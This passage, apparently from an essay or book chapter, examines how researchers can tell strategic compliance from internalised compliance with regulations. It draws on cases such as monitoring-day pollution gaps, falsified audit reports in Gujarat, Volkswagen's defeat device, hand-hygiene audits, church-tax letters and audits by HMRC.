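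Börzel's defence of the infringement data does not settle the dispute. In 2007 she surveyed legal experts at the Brussels offices of the 15 older member states. Fourteen replied, and more than two thirds of them saw no systematic bias towards particular states. This gives some support for using the data to compare Italy with Denmark, but comparing 1994 with 2014 would require the Commission to have enforced the rules equally strictly in both years. Her survey would not detect a Commission that had eased off against every state, which is what Kelemen and Pavone describe.

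Hofmann's later study, *What Happened to Centralised Enforcement?* (2026), complicates the picture of even treatment. He dates the start of the steep fall in referrals to Barroso's second term, which began in 2010. He finds that the Commission mainly cut back its action against the 15 older members, so Italy and Spain no longer stand out. The single market, once an enforcement priority, now gets little attention, while the environment remains one. He considers the true state of compliance across all of EU law almost impossible to measure, partly because it is unclear what some rules require until the court has interpreted them.

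Researchers should still be able to measure compliance with a sample of duties. Hofmann describes a project in which Thomas König and Lars Mäder had law graduates judge whether national laws correctly carried out 21 directives from 1999 and 2000. Without relying on the Commission's choice of cases, assessors could apply one standard to comparable directives from 1990 and 2012 to find out whether transposition had improved. Conduct would need a separate measure, such as the share of their waste water that towns treat.

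The most useful evidence on forbearance would be a random sample of closed EU Pilot files. An investigator would check whether each suspected violation was real and, if so, whether the government had changed its law or practice by the time the Commission closed the file. If governments had done so in nearly all the real cases, the quiet talks were working, but if many had changed nothing, the Commission was letting violations stand.

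### New members after the reward

The infringement record of the countries that joined the EU in 2004 and 2007 looks much more like internalisation. They had to adopt existing EU law before joining, and a purely strategic government might have let its standards slip once it had gained membership. In *After Conditionality*, Ulrich Sedelmeier (2008) found that the post-communist states that joined in 2004 had better infringement records in their first four years than almost all the older members. Börzel likewise finds that the twelve countries that joined in 2004 and 2007 complied well from the beginning.

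This resembles a withdrawal test in which the pressure that ended was the promise of membership. The withdrawal was only partial, because the new members could now face infringement cases and fines. Sedelmeier suggested that they had developed the capacity to pass EU legislation as candidates, and that they were unusually sensitive to shaming. The capacity would count as internalised compliance because it is learned practice, whereas sensitivity to shaming works only while somebody is watching.

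Greece, Spain and Portugal had also gained the reward of membership when they joined in the 1980s, and they went on to violate more EU law than the older members. The eastern candidates had received EU money, training and visiting experts from other countries' ministries, which may explain why they complied better. But enforcement also differed between the two groups. Börzel reports that the Commission became more aggressive in the late 1980s and concentrated on the three southern countries. If Kelemen and Pavone are right, it began to enforce less just as the eastern countries joined.

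The first years of membership are a poor period for judging compliance, because the Commission gives newcomers some grace before it starts proceedings. This grace period lasted two years for Greece and up to four for Spain and Portugal. Similar treatment of the eastern members would have covered much of the period Sedelmeier studied. The automatic cases for missed deadlines are less affected, but they show only whether a government has reported a law. Börzel cites research which found that more punctual transposition tended to be less complete and correct. Some of the new members' good record may therefore reflect symbolic adoption.

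### Cheap coal and closed factories

In other fields, researchers can measure conduct without counting an enforcer's cases. In 1990 the United States passed a law to limit sulphur dioxide from power stations, with the first limits due in 1995. *The Declining Trend in Sulfur Dioxide Emissions* (Denny Ellerman and Juan-Pablo Montero, 1998) found that emissions were already falling between 1985 and 1993, for reasons largely unrelated to the law. Railway freight had become cheaper, so power stations in the Midwest could afford low-sulphur coal from mines further west. Switching coal to save money would make a station's limit easier to meet, whether or not its managers cared about clean air or feared fines. Researchers can observe freight rates separately from emissions, so they can identify this kind of favourable change much more easily than one that makes EU law easier to obey.

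The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries for 2008 to 2012, generally relative to their 1990 emissions. Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period*, found that all 36 countries that took full part complied. Nine emitted more than their limits and made up the difference through the treaty's trading mechanisms. The 36 together beat their combined commitment by about 2.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, but about 2.2 billion tonnes of this was "hot air", the slack in the targets of formerly communist countries whose industries had shrunk after 1990.

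Even without the hot air, the group would narrowly have met its combined target, so economic collapse does not account for the whole result. The perfect score still overstates compliance because it leaves out the United States, which never ratified the treaty, and Canada, which withdrew from it. Both would have found their targets expensive to meet. The closure of the costliest plants lowered the river regulator's violation rate in the same way.

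### Duties that ask for little

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom had made the general argument in 1996, in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They argued that states may mostly sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. They were replying to scholars who had observed that states keep most of their treaties although few carry strong penalties, and had concluded that penalties matter little. Downs and his colleagues defined a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States will keep a shallow treaty with hardly any enforcement, but a deep one needs stronger penalties because each state has more to gain by cheating.

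A good record can still be meaningful. Governments have received 152 reasoned opinions over the EU's directive on natural habitats alone, so EU law has required some of them to do things they did not want to do. But a violation rate means little without an estimate of what the regulated bodies would have done had there been no duty. If the two plants on the river each discharge ten tonnes a year for commercial reasons, and their permits each allow twenty, neither will have any violations, even if their managers have never read the permits.

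## Does compliance hold when nobody is checking?

An observation test can show whether an official record reflects a regulated body's usual conduct, by measuring the same conduct when the body expects a check and when it does not. The test needs a second measure that the body does not know about or cannot influence. If a plant discharges more on nights when it expects no inspector, at least part of its good record depends on the inspector.

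Kelman built such a test into the experiment he published with his theory in 1958. In 1954, shortly before the US Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools, he played a recorded interview to students at a Black college. The speaker argued that some private Black colleges should stay all-Black even if segregation ended, a view most of the students would probably oppose. Kelman varied only how he introduced the speaker. Some students heard that the speaker ran a foundation that could cut off their college's money, others that he was a prominent student leader, and others that he was an expert on Black history.

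Each student then answered questions on the subject three times. They signed the first questionnaire and believed the speaker would see it. They completed the second immediately afterwards, anonymously, and the third a week or two later in a setting unconnected with the speaker. Students who thought the speaker controlled the money agreed with him more when they signed than when they were anonymous. Those who had heard the student leader agreed just as much on the anonymous second questionnaire, but less on the third. Agreement with the expert persisted across all three.

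Kelman identified the students who had agreed for the speaker's benefit by comparing signed questionnaires with anonymous ones. This comparison could not distinguish students who had heard the student leader from those who had heard the expert, so he needed the later questionnaire for that. Managers who behave well for the sake of their trade association would therefore also pass a test that compares their conduct when watched and unwatched. Unlike the students, who only had to give an opinion, a firm has to spend money to keep up its conduct when nobody is looking.

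### One day in six

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to carry out an observation test across the United States. Federal law limits the particles in each county's air. Measuring particles involves collecting filters and analysing them in a laboratory, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many monitoring sites run on only one day in six, which cuts the yearly cost of a site from about $41,000 to $21,000. The agency publishes the monitoring schedule in advance. A county that exceeds the limits faces stricter control of its factories and can lose federal money for roads, so it has a reason to want clean air on monitored days in particular.

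The second instrument was a NASA satellite that passes over at about 10.30 each morning and measures how much sunlight the particles in the air block. Zou compared its readings on monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. Particle levels were flat across the five unmonitored days and averaged 1.6 per cent lower on the monitored one, a gap about as large as that between weekdays and weekends.

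Few things other than the monitoring calendar repeat every six days, and Zou checked the remaining possibilities. There was no gap around sites that ran every day, or around more than 800 sites that mostly followed the same calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. Zou also followed 490 sites that closed. The gap around them was 2.1 per cent while they operated and disappeared after they closed, because someone had been cutting pollution on monitored days and stopped when monitoring ended. Pollution rose on the days that would have been monitored and changed little on the others.

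The average gap is small, but the gap exceeded 7 per cent when a county's fine-particle level in the previous month had been above the annual limit. There was no detectable gap when the level had been far below the limit. Strategic compliance would produce this pattern, because a county well within the limit gains nothing from one cleaner day.

Zou doubts that factories arranged this alone, since they rarely see last month's readings and a county may contain many of them. Local governments see the readings and can act on them. Many issue public warnings on bad days, urging residents to drive less and save energy. Across 346 cities and other areas, governments were 10 per cent more likely to begin a warning on a monitored day. That amounts to about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so they can explain only part of the gap. Still, they show that the government responsible for air quality may be the one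 acting strategically, rather than the polluting firms.

### False readings and changed conduct

A gap between an official record and a second measurement can arise in two ways. Let *R* be the pollution that the record shows, *A* the actual pollution during the check, and *U* the actual pollution when nobody is checking. Then

*U* − *R* = (*U* − *A*) + (*A* − *R*).

*U* − *A* measures the change in conduct, or how much cleaner the plant was when the inspector was there. If someone recorded a number lower than the true one, *A* − *R* is the size of that falsification. Zou measured the change in conduct by comparing satellite readings from monitored and unmonitored days, without relying on the official figures.

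Air monitoring in China offers evidence of false records. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) studied the country's switch to automated monitors, which left local officials less room to alter the readings. Cities switched on different days, and the study compared reported pollution just before and just after the switch in 654 separate analyses. Reported PM10 (particles up to ten micrometres across) rose at once by 35 per cent and stayed up. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the average rise was 28.2 micrograms per cubic metre. The estimated change was positive in more than 70 per cent of cities, and 33 of the positive estimates were statistically significant.

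Air would not become a third dirtier on the day automatic monitoring began, so the change must lie in the measuring. Greenstone and colleagues also found more under-reporting in poorer cities and in those whose air had really been dirtier. Manipulation of the earlier readings explains both patterns better than a difference between instruments does. If automatic instruments simply gave higher readings than manual ones, the jump might be larger where there was more pollution to measure, but it is hard to see why it would depend on a city's income. Manipulation of a city's readings is little evidence of whether its factories were obeying their own permits.

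The regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, whose inspections the earlier trial had doubled, also relied on private auditors. Each heavily polluting plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured how wrong the reports were and tested whether better incentives would correct them.

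The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a reformed audit system. Under this system, they allocated auditors at random and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a fifth of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit. In the second year, the more accurate auditors earned more. Near the end of that year, the engineers also made unannounced visits to plants under the old system, whose auditors did not know that anyone might check.

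Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles from their boilers, but the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, the auditors reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the engineers found it on their repeat visits.

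Most of the gap between *R* and *U* was probably false reporting, although some of it could reflect plants cleaning up for the auditor's visit. Plants knew the audit dates in advance and could have run their filters for the day. But plants that did so would not all have had readings just below the limit, and an auditor paid less than the cost of sampling has probably not taken all the samples. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were also 18 points less likely to report compliance under the reformed one.

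The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, and plants polluted less in response. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system than at plants under the old system. Part of this gap comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

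Most of the reduction seems to have come from the dirtiest plants, which faced the most severe penalties. When the regulator acted against plants that were over the limit by less than half, it threatened closure or cut off the power in under 10 per cent of cases, compared with over 70 per cent for plants at more than ten times the limit. Plants appear to have cleaned up where honest reports made punishment likely, and hardly at all otherwise. This is better evidence of strategic compliance than the false reports, because it concerns the plants' own conduct.

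An authority can also mislead by not measuring pollution on days when it is high. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether American air monitors tended to shut down when the local government had forecast bad air and issued an alert. They examined more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters that appeared to do so in 14 metropolitan areas. Anyone who compares an official record with a second source should therefore check which days are missing from the official record.

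### Volkswagen

In the extreme case, a product detects the test and changes its behaviour. Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software, called a defeat device, that recognised a laboratory emissions test from signs such as speed and the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, so the cars met the American limit for nitrogen oxides in official tests. In 2014 Gregory Thompson and colleagues at West Virginia University published on-road measurements made with portable instruments. One Volkswagen model emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. A diesel car from a different manufacturer mostly stayed within the limit, so road driving alone could not explain the excess.

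The laboratory had recorded the cars' emissions accurately, so *A* and *R* were the same and the whole gap lay between *A* and *U*. A more honest or more careful laboratory would not have found that gap, because only an instrument outside the test could detect it. Zou cites this road study as one of the rare cases in which researchers have compared their own measurements with a regulator's. The motive is also unusually clear, because engineers had to write the switch into the software.

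### Calculation or a reminder?

Most gaps between watched and unwatched conduct are harder to interpret. Hospital staff should clean their hands at several points in caring for a patient, and hospitals commonly check this by having an auditor stand on the ward and count. In *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, Srigley, Furness and colleagues (2014) compared these visits with an electronic count. The Hawthorne effect is a change in people's behaviour because they know they are being observed. For eight months on two organ-transplant wards, an electronic system recorded every use of soap or hand rub and tracked where the auditors were.

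Srigley and colleagues found that hospital staff used hallway hand-hygiene dispensers about three times as often when an auditor could see them. The increase came after the auditor arrived, so it can't be explained by auditors choosing the busiest hallways. But the study counted uses per dispenser, and some staff may have used a dispenser in the auditor's view instead of one inside a patient's room, which would not have made hands cleaner overall.

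An intensive-care study avoids much of that difficulty because it counted dispenser uses per patient. *Quantifying the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance through comparing direct observation* (Hagel and colleagues, 2015) compared dispenser use during 48 two-hour audits with use during the rest of the same eight-hour shifts. Healio's *'Hawthorne effect' sways hand hygiene compliance* (2015) reports five uses per patient per hour with an observer and two without. The counts did not separate staff from visitors. If visitors used the dispensers at a steady rate throughout, the ratio for staff alone would be larger.

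Workload is another possible explanation. *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, a study using Wi-Fi-connected dispensers, notes that the need for hand cleaning in intensive care varies widely with patients' illnesses and that dispenser use fluctuates over the day. If auditors preferred busy hours, they would see more cleaning even if staff did not change their behaviour when watched. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, a São Paulo study, addressed this by using infrared sensors to count both cleanings and occasions for cleaning. When an observer was present, the observer recorded 65 per cent compliance and the sensors recorded 71 per cent. With no observer, the sensors recorded 40 per cent over 26,421 occasions. The observer's and sensors' figures were roughly similar when both were in use, so sensor error does not explain the drop,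 but the figure without observers includes nights, when staffing may differ.

This evidence makes it fairly certain that an observer raises compliance, but the reason is less clear. Some nurses may clean their hands only to avoid a reprimand, while others may believe in hand cleaning but sometimes forget until they see the auditor. Scholz similarly explained the effect of workplace inspections as a prompt to managers who already wanted safe plants. According to the review *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*, observers have more effect when there are many occasions to comply, when compliance is low to begin with and when complying is easy. This is consistent with both explanations, because an easy action takes little effort to perform for show and is also easy for a reminder to trigger.

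How quickly an auditor's effect fades might help to distinguish the calculating nurse from the forgetful one. The calculating nurse would stop complying as soon as the auditor left, while the forgetful one might carry on for a while. In *Out of sight, out of mind*, Vaisman, Bannerman and Matelski (2020) used electronic monitoring after auditors left and found that their effect lasted only a limited time. That finding alone does not distinguish the two, because on a busy ward the forgetful nurse may also stop within minutes as the reminder wears off.

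A better test would vary the reminder and the stakes separately. A hospital could install a light that flashes when someone enters a patient's room, without recording who cleans their hands. If the light raised compliance as much as an auditor did, forgetfulness would be the main problem. The hospital could also compare auditors who report names with equally visible ones who collect only anonymous totals. A larger effect from the auditors who report names would point to calculation, or at least to concern for reputation. Zou's satellite study contains a rough version of this comparison. The sites for unregulated pollutants had much the same calendar and drew the same attention to the air, but nothing depended on their readings, and there was no gap between monitored and unmonitored days.

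### When a strategic firm shows no gap

A firm may behave the same way whether or not anyone is watching because switching back and forth costs too much. Zou points out that coal-fired power stations often run around the clock, so adjusting their output to a monitoring schedule would be very expensive. Makers of wood products use only about 60 per cent of their capacity, so they can more easily move work from one day to another. Counties with an unusually high share of jobs in wood products were more likely to be among the tenth with the largest gaps in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days. This does not show that power companies care more about clean air.

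The plants on the river could differ in the same way. Suppose one of them treats its water with living bacteria that would die if treatment stopped and would take weeks to replace. It would treat its water every night, inspected or not. If inspections ended for good, its managers might still shut down treatment, because they would lose the bacteria only once. An observation test cannot detect this because it compares watched and unwatched moments while the inspection system remains in place, so finding out would require removing that system.

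A strategic firm will also show no gap if it cannot tell when someone is checking. Suppose treatment costs a plant £1,000 a day, an inspector comes on one day in six, and the fine for untreated discharge is £10,000. If the plant knows the inspection dates, it treats its water only on those days. If the inspector comes at random, the expected fine for not treating is about £1,667 a day, which is more than treatment costs, so the plant treats its water every day, inspected or not. Its motives are the same in both cases. This may be why Zou found no gap around monitors that ran every day.

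Unpredictable checks do not always improve conduct. If the fine were £5,000, the plant with the calendar would still treat its water one day in six. Under random visits, its expected fine would be only £833 a day, too little to make it treat its water at all. But inspectors would find a violation on every visit, so the regulator would know the plant was not complying.

A clear gap between a firm's compliance when watched and when unwatched is good evidence that its conduct depends on being watched, once the researcher has accounted for forgetfulness. The absence of a gap is much weaker evidence of internalised compliance. That evidence is strongest when the firm knew exactly when it was unwatched and could easily have cut back.

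### Notice, independence and the size of the gap

To expose strategic compliance, a researcher should leave the official checks as predictable as they already are and take a second measurement at an unpredictable time. The Gujarat trial did roughly this, with audits on agreed dates and unannounced repeat visits. Even under the reformed system, audits showed compliance about 5 percentage points more often than the repeat visits did. The trial could not establish whether auditors were still shading their reports or plants were cleaning up for the agreed date. An independent sensor running throughout, with readings hidden from both plant and auditor, could have distinguished the two by measuring actual pollution on audit days and repeat-visit days.

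A regulator could measure the effect of notice with a simple trial, randomly giving some plants a week's warning of an inspection and others none, and having the same inspectors use the same method at both. If the warned plants had fewer violations, the difference would be the effect of notice, though some of it might come from managers who used the week to repair faults they had overlooked. A hidden sensor that kept recording for a month afterwards would show whether the repairs lasted.

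Unannounced checks are easier when an inspector only needs to look, as in a restaurant kitchen or perhaps an AI developer's access logs, than when the check takes preparation. Zou thinks random air sampling might be impractical because staff must set up and collect the filters, and a random calendar drawn up each January might leak to the people being monitored. An alternative is to check more often. Around sites that ran one day in three, the gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days was under 0.3 per cent and not statistically significant. This schedule may still leave some room for gaming, since Zou did detect a response around such sites when they were far from any monitor that ran daily.

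The second instrument has to be independent and stay independent. Automation made Chinese air readings harder to falsify, but private firms now run the monitors. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) examines the contracts that Chinese cities sign with the firms assigned to operate their monitoring stations, and finds a discernible drop in air pollution around the signing. As its title indicates, the study interprets those contracts as a form of capture. Duflo and colleagues, who followed their own reform for only two years, similarly worried that the engineers who repeated the readings might eventually collude with the auditors.

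Before collecting data, the researcher should also state how large a gap would matter. Otherwise researchers can report a trivial gap from a very large study as a discovery, or treat a small study's failure to find a gap as proof of good conduct. The study with Wi-Fi dispensers needed only ten observation periods to find a statistically significant gap, because hand cleaning changes so much when observers are present. Zou needed 13 years of satellite readings to measure a gap of 1.6 per cent.

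Suppose the river regulator decides that a gap of 5 percentage points would matter, with violations at 10 per cent of announced visits and 15 per cent of unannounced ones. It would need about 680 visits of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that gap at the usual standard of statistical significance. With 50 of each, the chance would be only about 12 per cent, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be almost no evidence against such a gap. By contrast, Zou's result for sites that ran one day in three was precise enough to rule out a gap half as large as the one around sites that ran one day in six.

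How large a gap must be to matter depends on what the official figure is used to decide. An average difference of 1.6 per cent in particle levels is unlikely to change many counties' legal status, but Zou found a difference of 7 per cent in counties close to the limit, and a gap of that size could change theirs.

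## Does compliance last when the pressure is removed?

A regulator can test whether compliance lasts by permanently ending inspections, and a researcher can study a case where a regulator ended them for other reasons.

### How much of the improvement remains

Persistence is the share of the original improvement that remains after the pressure ends. Suppose 50 per cent of plants comply before a regulator starts inspecting, 80 per cent comply while it inspects, and 65 per cent comply a year after it stops. Inspections raised compliance by 30 points and 15 of those points remain, so

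persistence = (after − before) / (during − before) = (65 − 50) / (80 − 50) = 0.5.

The figure can be negative. If only 40 per cent of plants complied after inspections ended, persistence would be minus one third, and it would have been better not to inspect the plants. The measure also leaves out the 50 per cent of plants that complied before inspections began. Those plants may well have internalised the duty, but not because of inspections.

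A single before-and-after comparison mixes the effect of inspections with the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime. Suppose chemicals became cheaper, and compliance at the end is 60 per cent among plants that were never inspected, 65 per cent among plants where inspections stopped, and 85 per cent among plants that are still inspected. Past inspections then raise compliance by only 5 percentage points, while continuing inspections raise it by 25. Persistence is therefore 5/25, or 0.2, rather than the 0.5 that the before-and-after comparison gives.

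To test whether compliance lasts, the regulator needs three groups: plants it never inspects, plants it keeps inspecting, and plants it inspects for a time and then stops inspecting. Random assignment matters because regulators otherwise tend to stop visiting the plants they trust. Those plants would probably have complied anyway, which makes compliance seem more lasting than it is.

If a regulator can't choose at random, it can end inspections in one district in January, in another in July and in a third the following January. Districts that still have inspectors can then be compared with those that don't. Staggering the dates helps separate the effect of withdrawal from that of, say, a price change, which would affect every district at the same time. This works only if the order of withdrawal is unrelated to how the plants are behaving, and if plants due to lose their inspectors later don't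 relax early.

### A duty that nobody had enforced

Protestants in one metropolitan area of Bavaria are legally required to pay a local church tax of €5 to €100 a year, depending on income. Each May the church writes to its members, who work out what they owe and send the money. The church could check these amounts against members' income tax returns, but until 2012 it never had.

Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues (2014), in *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance*, linked 35,603 church members' payments to their tax records, so they knew what each person owed. Among those who received the usual letter, 20.9 per cent paid at least the full amount. Of those who paid less, about nine in ten paid nothing. Just over half of the full payers paid exactly what they owed, and the rest gave extra, which the church welcomes as a donation.

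Some of these people might have paid because they wrongly thought that the church checked. In 2012 the researchers randomly varied the letter, and one version explicitly told members that nobody verified their own assessments. This version had no detectable effect on people who had paid in full the year before, and people who had underpaid complied only slightly less. So the mistaken fear of being checked explains very little of the payment.

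In other versions of the letter, the church announced that it would check 10, 20 or 50 per cent of members. Previous underpayers became almost 30 per cent more likely to raise their payment, though most still paid little or nothing. Their response did not clearly differ between the three percentages. Previous full payers did not respond measurably to any of these letters.

About a fifth of these members complied without enforcement. Dwenger and colleagues think many did so from a sense of duty to the law, because people who simply liked their parish would have given sums above and below what they owed instead of clustering at the exact amount. This is plausible, but people who wanted to give something and had no amount in mind might also have used the figure in the tax table. The sums are also small, and members who resent the tax can leave the church, so I wouldn't expect one firm in five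 to spend £200,000 a year on waste water without enforcement.

### Partial withdrawals

In practice, most withdrawals of pressure remove one kind and leave others in place, as accession did for new EU members. Something similar happened in Cambodia's garment industry, where the UN's International Labour Organisation ran the Better Factories Cambodia programme from 2001. Its monitors visited exporting factories unannounced and checked about 405 points of labour law and international standards. Until November 2006 the programme also published the names of factories and their violations. It then stopped naming factories but kept inspecting them.

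Ang, Brown and colleagues (2012), in *Public Disclosure, Reputation Sensitivity, and Labor Law Compliance*, analysed 1,154 of these inspections. Factories whose main buyer published reports on its social responsibility kept improving after naming ended, but more slowly. Factories without such a buyer got worse, though they did not fall back to their starting level.

Average compliance rose less between factories' first and second visits after the programme stopped naming factories. It rose from 82.5 to 84.8 per cent while the programme named them, and from 88.3 to 88.4 per cent afterwards. Part of this difference may be unrelated to publicity, since a factory that starts at 88 per cent has fewer easy problems left to fix.

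Naming ended for every factory at once, and no comparable group was exempt from the start, so nobody can properly calculate persistence from these data. Also, 37 of the first 119 factories have no recorded second visit, and Ang and colleagues assume that they closed. If bad employers were more likely to close, the surviving factories' record would look better than the industry's.

Still, later events support the view that publicity mattered. According to Harvard Business School's summary of the study, the programme resumed naming factories in 2013. In *Lights On*, Robertson compared changes in factories' compliance after naming resumed and found an improvement. Because the effect weakened when naming stopped and recovered when it restarted, coincidence is a less likely explanation than it would be for a single change.

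The US EPA suddenly relaxed enforcement on 26 March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. It announced that it would not pursue penalties for missed pollution monitoring, testing and reporting, according to Brookings' *Amid COVID-19, don't ignore the links between poor air quality*. *More Permission to Pollute*, by EDGI, a group that tracks environmental data, reports that the policy covered firms that claimed the pandemic had affected them.

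Claudia Persico and Kathryn Johnson (2021) compared counties with many industrial sites on the EPA's register of toxic releases with counties that had few. The study covered almost 1,800 counties, and the dividing line was six sites, according to Greenwire's *Study of emissions and virus deaths implicates EPA policy* (2020). After the announcement, pollution rose by an average of 11.8 per cent in the counties with more sites. The readings came from separate air monitors, which mattered because firms had just been allowed to skip some of their own reports.

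Canary Media's *Wheeler dismisses study claiming EPA role in elevated air pollution, COVID-19 cases* reports that the EPA's administrator, Andrew Wheeler, rejected the study. There are good reasons for caution apart from his. The pandemic changed traffic, production and staffing in the same weeks, and it may have affected heavily industrial counties differently from others. Even if the announcement did cause the rise, some plants may have neglected their filters because maintenance crews were ill. The study also doesn't measure how much enforcement had cleaned the air beforehand, so it can suggest that some compliance depended on pressure but can't show what share lasted without it.

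### What a tax inspector still knows

A tax audit puts temporary pressure on a taxpayer. Between the tax years 1998/99 and 2008/09, Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), randomly selected more than 53,000 individual returns for audit. In *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, Advani, Elming and Shaw (2019) compared the selected taxpayers with others who were eligible but not selected.

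More than a third of the completed audits found underpaid tax, and the average audit recovered £826. Over the next five years, an audited taxpayer reported about £1,230 more tax in total than one in the comparison group, though only people whose returns had contained errors changed their reporting. The effect peaked after two years, partly because many people had already filed their next return before the audit began, and had almost disappeared by the eighth. In the published version, Advani and colleagues (2023) attribute 60 to 65 per cent of the revenue from audits to this later change in reporting.

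Advani and colleagues tested three explanations for this effect other than people having learned a lesson. If an audit had convinced people that penalties were harsher than they had thought, the effect should have been permanent. If it had made them expect to be caught, the effect should have faded at the same rate for every kind of income. If it had given HMRC information, the effect should have lasted longest for income that is easy to predict from the previous year's.

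The results fit the third explanation best. Six years after its peak, the effect on reported pension income was still at 80 per cent of the peak, while the effects on self-employment income and dividends were close to zero after three years. A pension barely changes from year to year. Somebody who declared a £9,000 pension during an audit can hardly declare £5,000 the next year without attracting attention, whereas a plumber who declares less might really have earned less.

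People with different kinds of income may differ in honesty, so Advani and colleagues also looked at taxpayers with two sources of income and compared how quickly the effect faded for each source. The effect on the less stable source faded faster in eight of ten comparisons, which they calculate would happen by chance 5.5 per cent of the time. The true probability is probably higher, because the ten comparisons reuse the same five sources of income.

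If they are right, HMRC's records still put some pressure on taxpayers after the audit ended, and a researcher who counted five years of better reporting as internalised compliance would be mistaken. Some taxpayers may nevertheless have learned the rules from having their errors corrected. Christiansen (2024), in *Dynamic effects of tax audits and the role of intentions*, uses auditors' judgements of how willing each self-employed taxpayer was to comply, across more than 17,000 randomly audited returns. Such judgements help to separate people who had made honest mistakes from people who had been hiding income.

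### Penalties that weaken the motive

In early 1998, parents at ten private day-care centres in Haifa sometimes arrived late to collect their children, and a teacher had to wait with them. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, recorded late arrivals for four weeks. They then chose six centres at random and introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child for delays of more than ten minutes. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour at the time. At the start of week 17 they removed the fine without explanation and kept recording late arrivals for four more weeks.

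| | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late arrivals per week, centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Late arrivals per week, centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after the fine ended. The usual explanation is crowding out, in which an outside penalty or reward weakens a person's own motive. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues argue in *Is a Fine Still a Price?* that the fine turned extra care into a commodity. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting could now buy the time. In the earlier sum, the fine raised *pF* a little and lowered *m* a lot, and *m* did not recover when the fine was removed.

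Gneezy and Rustichini themselves proposed a different model, in which the fine gave parents information. The contract had not mentioned lateness, so a parent who was often late might have feared a serious penalty, such as losing the child's place. Once the centre announced a fine, parents concluded that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen, and they still believed this after the fine ended.

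Both accounts fit the figures, but a researcher could test between them without fining anybody, by having some centres tell parents that lateness had never led to more than a reminder. If lateness rose there too, parents had been responding to uncertainty about the consequences. If it stayed the same, guilt would be the better explanation.

The experiment was small, with ten centres and four weeks of observation after the fine ended. A French city later introduced fines at its municipal day-care centres, and lateness fell. But parents there had helped to plan the scheme, and the city stressed the trouble lateness caused staff. The fine also rose with the delay and the family's income, and families who were persistently late could lose their place. Any of these differences might explain the opposite result.

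Dwenger and colleagues report in the 2016 version of their study that the threat of checks in the Bavarian church letters did not crowd out members' own motives either. But their payment records end with the year of the letters, so they could not see whether full payers became less reliable once the threats had gone, which would have been the closer parallel with Haifa.

Some letters offered the chance of a reward, either a cash prize or public thanks in a newspaper. J-PAL's *The Role of Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance in Germany* reports that members who already gave more than they owed gave even more, but previous underpayers became 16 per cent less likely to raise their payment. Dwenger and colleagues suggest that the rewards made a compulsory tax look voluntary.

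Merely mentioning the law can have a similar effect. Germany's Catholic Church collects a levy as if it were a donation, although legally it is a tax. *Do Norms on Contribution Behavior Affect Intrinsic Motivation?* reports an experiment in which telling members that the levy was a tax crowded out the intrinsic motivation of weakly motivated members, while strongly motivated members did not respond. If firms respond similarly, a new penalty would weaken motivation least at committed plants and most at plants whose managers care only a little, and a regulator may oversee many such plants.

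### Equipment, beliefs, habit or commitment

When compliance outlasts the pressure, there are at least four possible reasons. One is that the firm has already paid for the equipment. Suppose a treatment works costs £1 million to build and £20,000 a year to run, and running it pleases a customer whose approval is worth £30,000 a year. A calculating firm would not build the works without the threat of inspection, but having built it under that threat, the firm may well keep it running until it needs replacing.

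Managers may also be slow to realise that enforcement has ended. If inspectors used to come twice a year and nobody has come for eight months, managers may think the inspectors are only late. Compliance that continues for this reason is strategic, though based on a false belief, and it will fade as managers learn that enforcement has ended.

Operators may also keep complying out of habit, switching the treatment on each morning because they always have. Where the habit is learned practice, it counts as internalised compliance. Ang and colleagues offer this sort of explanation for Cambodia, where they think enforcement pushed factories to try more humane ways of managing people, some of which turned out to raise productivity.

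The remaining explanation is commitment: managers have come to accept the duty and would make real sacrifices to meet it. With further measurements, a regulator can tell any two of the four explanations apart.

| Rival explanations | What to measure | What would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment or false beliefs | Conduct after a clear announcement that inspections have ended | Plants relying on false beliefs stop, while plants with cheap-to-run equipment continue |
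| Equipment or habit | Duties that take daily effort but no equipment | Only habit would keep these going |
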